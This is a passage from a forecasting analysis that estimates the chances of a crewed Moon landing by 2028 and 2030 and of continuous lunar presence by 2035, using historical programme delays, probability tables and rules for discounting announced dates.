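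A successful refuelling test would be stronger evidence. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) explains that spacecraft have transferred ordinary propellants since 1978, but nobody has moved hundreds of tonnes of supercold ones. The lander must refuel in two separate orbits, according to Dinner's *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (2026). In October NASA's safety panel called for a review of the mission design because of the refuelling, SatNews reports in *NASA Safety Panel Urges Architecture Review Over Lunar Lander Refueling Demands* (2026). If SpaceX passed the test by mid-2027, a forecaster might raise the chance that its lander is ready from 15% to 30%. With the other inputs unchanged, including the 6% chance that both landers are ready, the chance of a landing by the end of 2028 would rise from 14% to 23%.

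GAO found that by September 2023, eight of the lander's 13 key events had slipped by at least six months. NASA set the baseline three months later, so lowering the probability further for those delays would count them twice. NASA's efforts to speed up the landers are more recent. In April, CSIS's *What Comes Next for Artemis?* found nothing in the revised plan specifically aimed at speeding them up, and in October NASA announced simpler designs. The simpler designs may help, but by Flyvbjerg and Budzier's standard they don't justify a higher probability until a test shows that they save some time.

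NASA could also meet the deadline with a smaller mission. Astronomy's *NASA overhauls Artemis, adds second mission before first lunar landing* reports that Isaacman has already moved Artemis III forward while cutting what it would do. If a crew landed but stayed inside, the flight would count as a crewed landing without work on the surface, and NASA wouldn't need the new surface suits. Raising the chance for the shared systems from 60% to 75% would bring the estimate to 18%.

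### A crewed landing by anyone by the end of 2030

Two more years raise the American chance considerably, but the size of the increase depends on how delay is measured. SpaceX's lander could be 34 months late and still be ready by the end of 2030. All five crew systems were later than that, although Orion missed the limit by only two months. This record gives 14% for the low case. If delay is measured as a ratio instead, the lander could take 84 months rather than the planned 50, or about 1.7 times as long. Orion took 1.4 times as long as planned, which is within that limit. With the rocket and its ground systems counted as one system, one of four was within the limit, which gives 33%. The high case uses the robotic landers, because four of the seven orders with a known result launched within 34 months.

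China's stated deadline is the end of 2029, which leaves room for a one-year delay. Four of China's ten dated events were no more than 12 months late, which gives a probability of 42%. None of the five events announced at least four years ahead met that limit, which gives 14%. Measured against the more lenient official dates, seven of the ten met it, which gives 67%. China announced the landing more than six years ahead, but it has kept the date for three years and has three years left, so the middle case uses all ten events.

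| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each American lander ready in time | 14% | 33% | 56% |
| If one is ready, the other is too | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Test flight, rocket, capsule and suits ready | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| American landing (*p*) | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| Chinese landing (*q*) | 14% | 42% | 67% |
| 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) | 29% | 66% | 89% |
| China's chance if the United States lands | 20% | 50% | 80% |
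| **Landing by anyone by the end of 2030** | **28%** | **63%** | **80%** |

The estimate is therefore 63%, with a range of 28% to 80%. With two countries trying, the chance is about one and a half times what it would be with either alone. The correction for shared causes is small because the two programmes have no hardware, suppliers or budget in common, though either government might spend less if its rival gave up. Both countries' chances are also too high if crewed landers are harder than the capsules, modules and robotic probes in these classes.

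In May, Kalshi's prices for which country would land next, before 2031, added up to 91%, well above the middle estimate. That includes five percentage points for India, which are hard to defend. The rest of the gap comes mainly from a difference in how much weight to give past delays compared with recent progress.

### Continuous presence by the end of 2035

A continuous presence on the Moon requires several achievements in a row. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities together. The calculation covers only NASA because China's basic station may not have a crew in 2035.

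| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lands a crew by the end of 2031 | 22% | 50% | 75% |
| Crews then land every six months or so by the end of 2033 | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| A crew then lives in a habitat by the end of 2034 | 14% | 25% | 43% |
| Crews then relieve each other without a gap by the end of 2035 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| **Continuous presence by the end of 2035** | **Below 0.1%** | **2%** | **11%** |

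The probabilities of a landing extend the American estimates by a year. Those for regular flights are judgements. SpaceX's capsule soon kept up a similar pace of flights, but the rocket meant to carry crews to the Moon has flown only twice.

NASA plans to deliver the habitat in October 2032 at the earliest, which leaves at most 27 months for delays. None of the five crew systems would have met that limit, but two of China's five long-range events would have. The low and high figures come from these two classes, and the middle one lies between them. The last stage would require NASA to deliver supplies faster than a permanent crew used them, which nobody has done beyond Earth orbit.

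Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can make a forecast too low if each one is estimated without assuming that the earlier stages succeeded. The 30% in the last row is the probability given regular landings and a working habitat, and it would be far lower without that assumption.

The International Space Station provides a separate check. President Reagan ordered a permanently crewed station in January 1984 and wanted it within a decade. Its first long-stay crew arrived nearly 17 years after the order. If the Moon base takes as long from its March 2026 plan, continuous presence would begin around the start of 2043. The last phase of NASA's March schedule ran to 2036, so continuous presence by 2035 would probably require the agency to finish early, which large projects seldom do.

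Cheap reusable rockets are the best reason to expect faster progress. If they raised the chance of regular landings to 90% and of continuous crewing to 70%, the middle estimate would be 8%, because the chances of the habitat and the first landing would still keep it low.

The quartiles of the Metaculus forecast imply about a 25% chance that people will have moved into a permanent settlement by August 2035, more than twice the high case here. This is weak evidence because it comes from 69 forecasters with no money at stake, but they may be allowing for a breakthrough unlike anything in past projects. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) concedes that the outside view can miss outcomes that have no precedent. A forecaster who expects such a breakthrough should say which stage it would speed up and by how much.

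### Rules for a newly announced date

These rules turn the measured delays into starting points. They apply to a date for something new, and each delay should be added once.

| Who announces it | What the date is for | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| A president or prime minister | Any milestone | Set it aside and use the agency's technical date |
| NASA | A new vehicle for crews | Add four years to the baseline, or double the planned time |
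| NASA's contractors | A robotic delivery to the Moon | Add at least two years, and allow for a failed landing |
| China | An event less than four years away | Add one year |
| China | An event four or more years away | Add about two and a quarter years |
| A large company with paying customers | A new heavy rocket | Add four years, with about a one-in-five chance that it never flies |
| Elon Musk | A new vehicle | Triple the time he gives |
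| A company without a firm customer | People on or around the Moon | At most a one-in-seven chance within ten years of the date |

The milestone matters as well:

- **Crewed landing.** Find the system that is likely to be ready last and discount its date. If all the main hardware has already flown and the launch is only months away, add a few months at most.
- **Repeated short stays.** Use the actual gaps between recent flights until crews have landed at the planned pace at least twice.
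- **Outpost.** Estimate the chance that a government will pay for the habitat and power supply before adding any delay, since most past Moon bases never got that far.
- **Continuous presence.** Multiply the chances of the stages, because adding years to the date assumes that it will happen eventually.

Before applying any of these, a forecaster should write down what has to happen for the date to count as met. Otherwise, an agency can scale back the mission and still appear to be on time.
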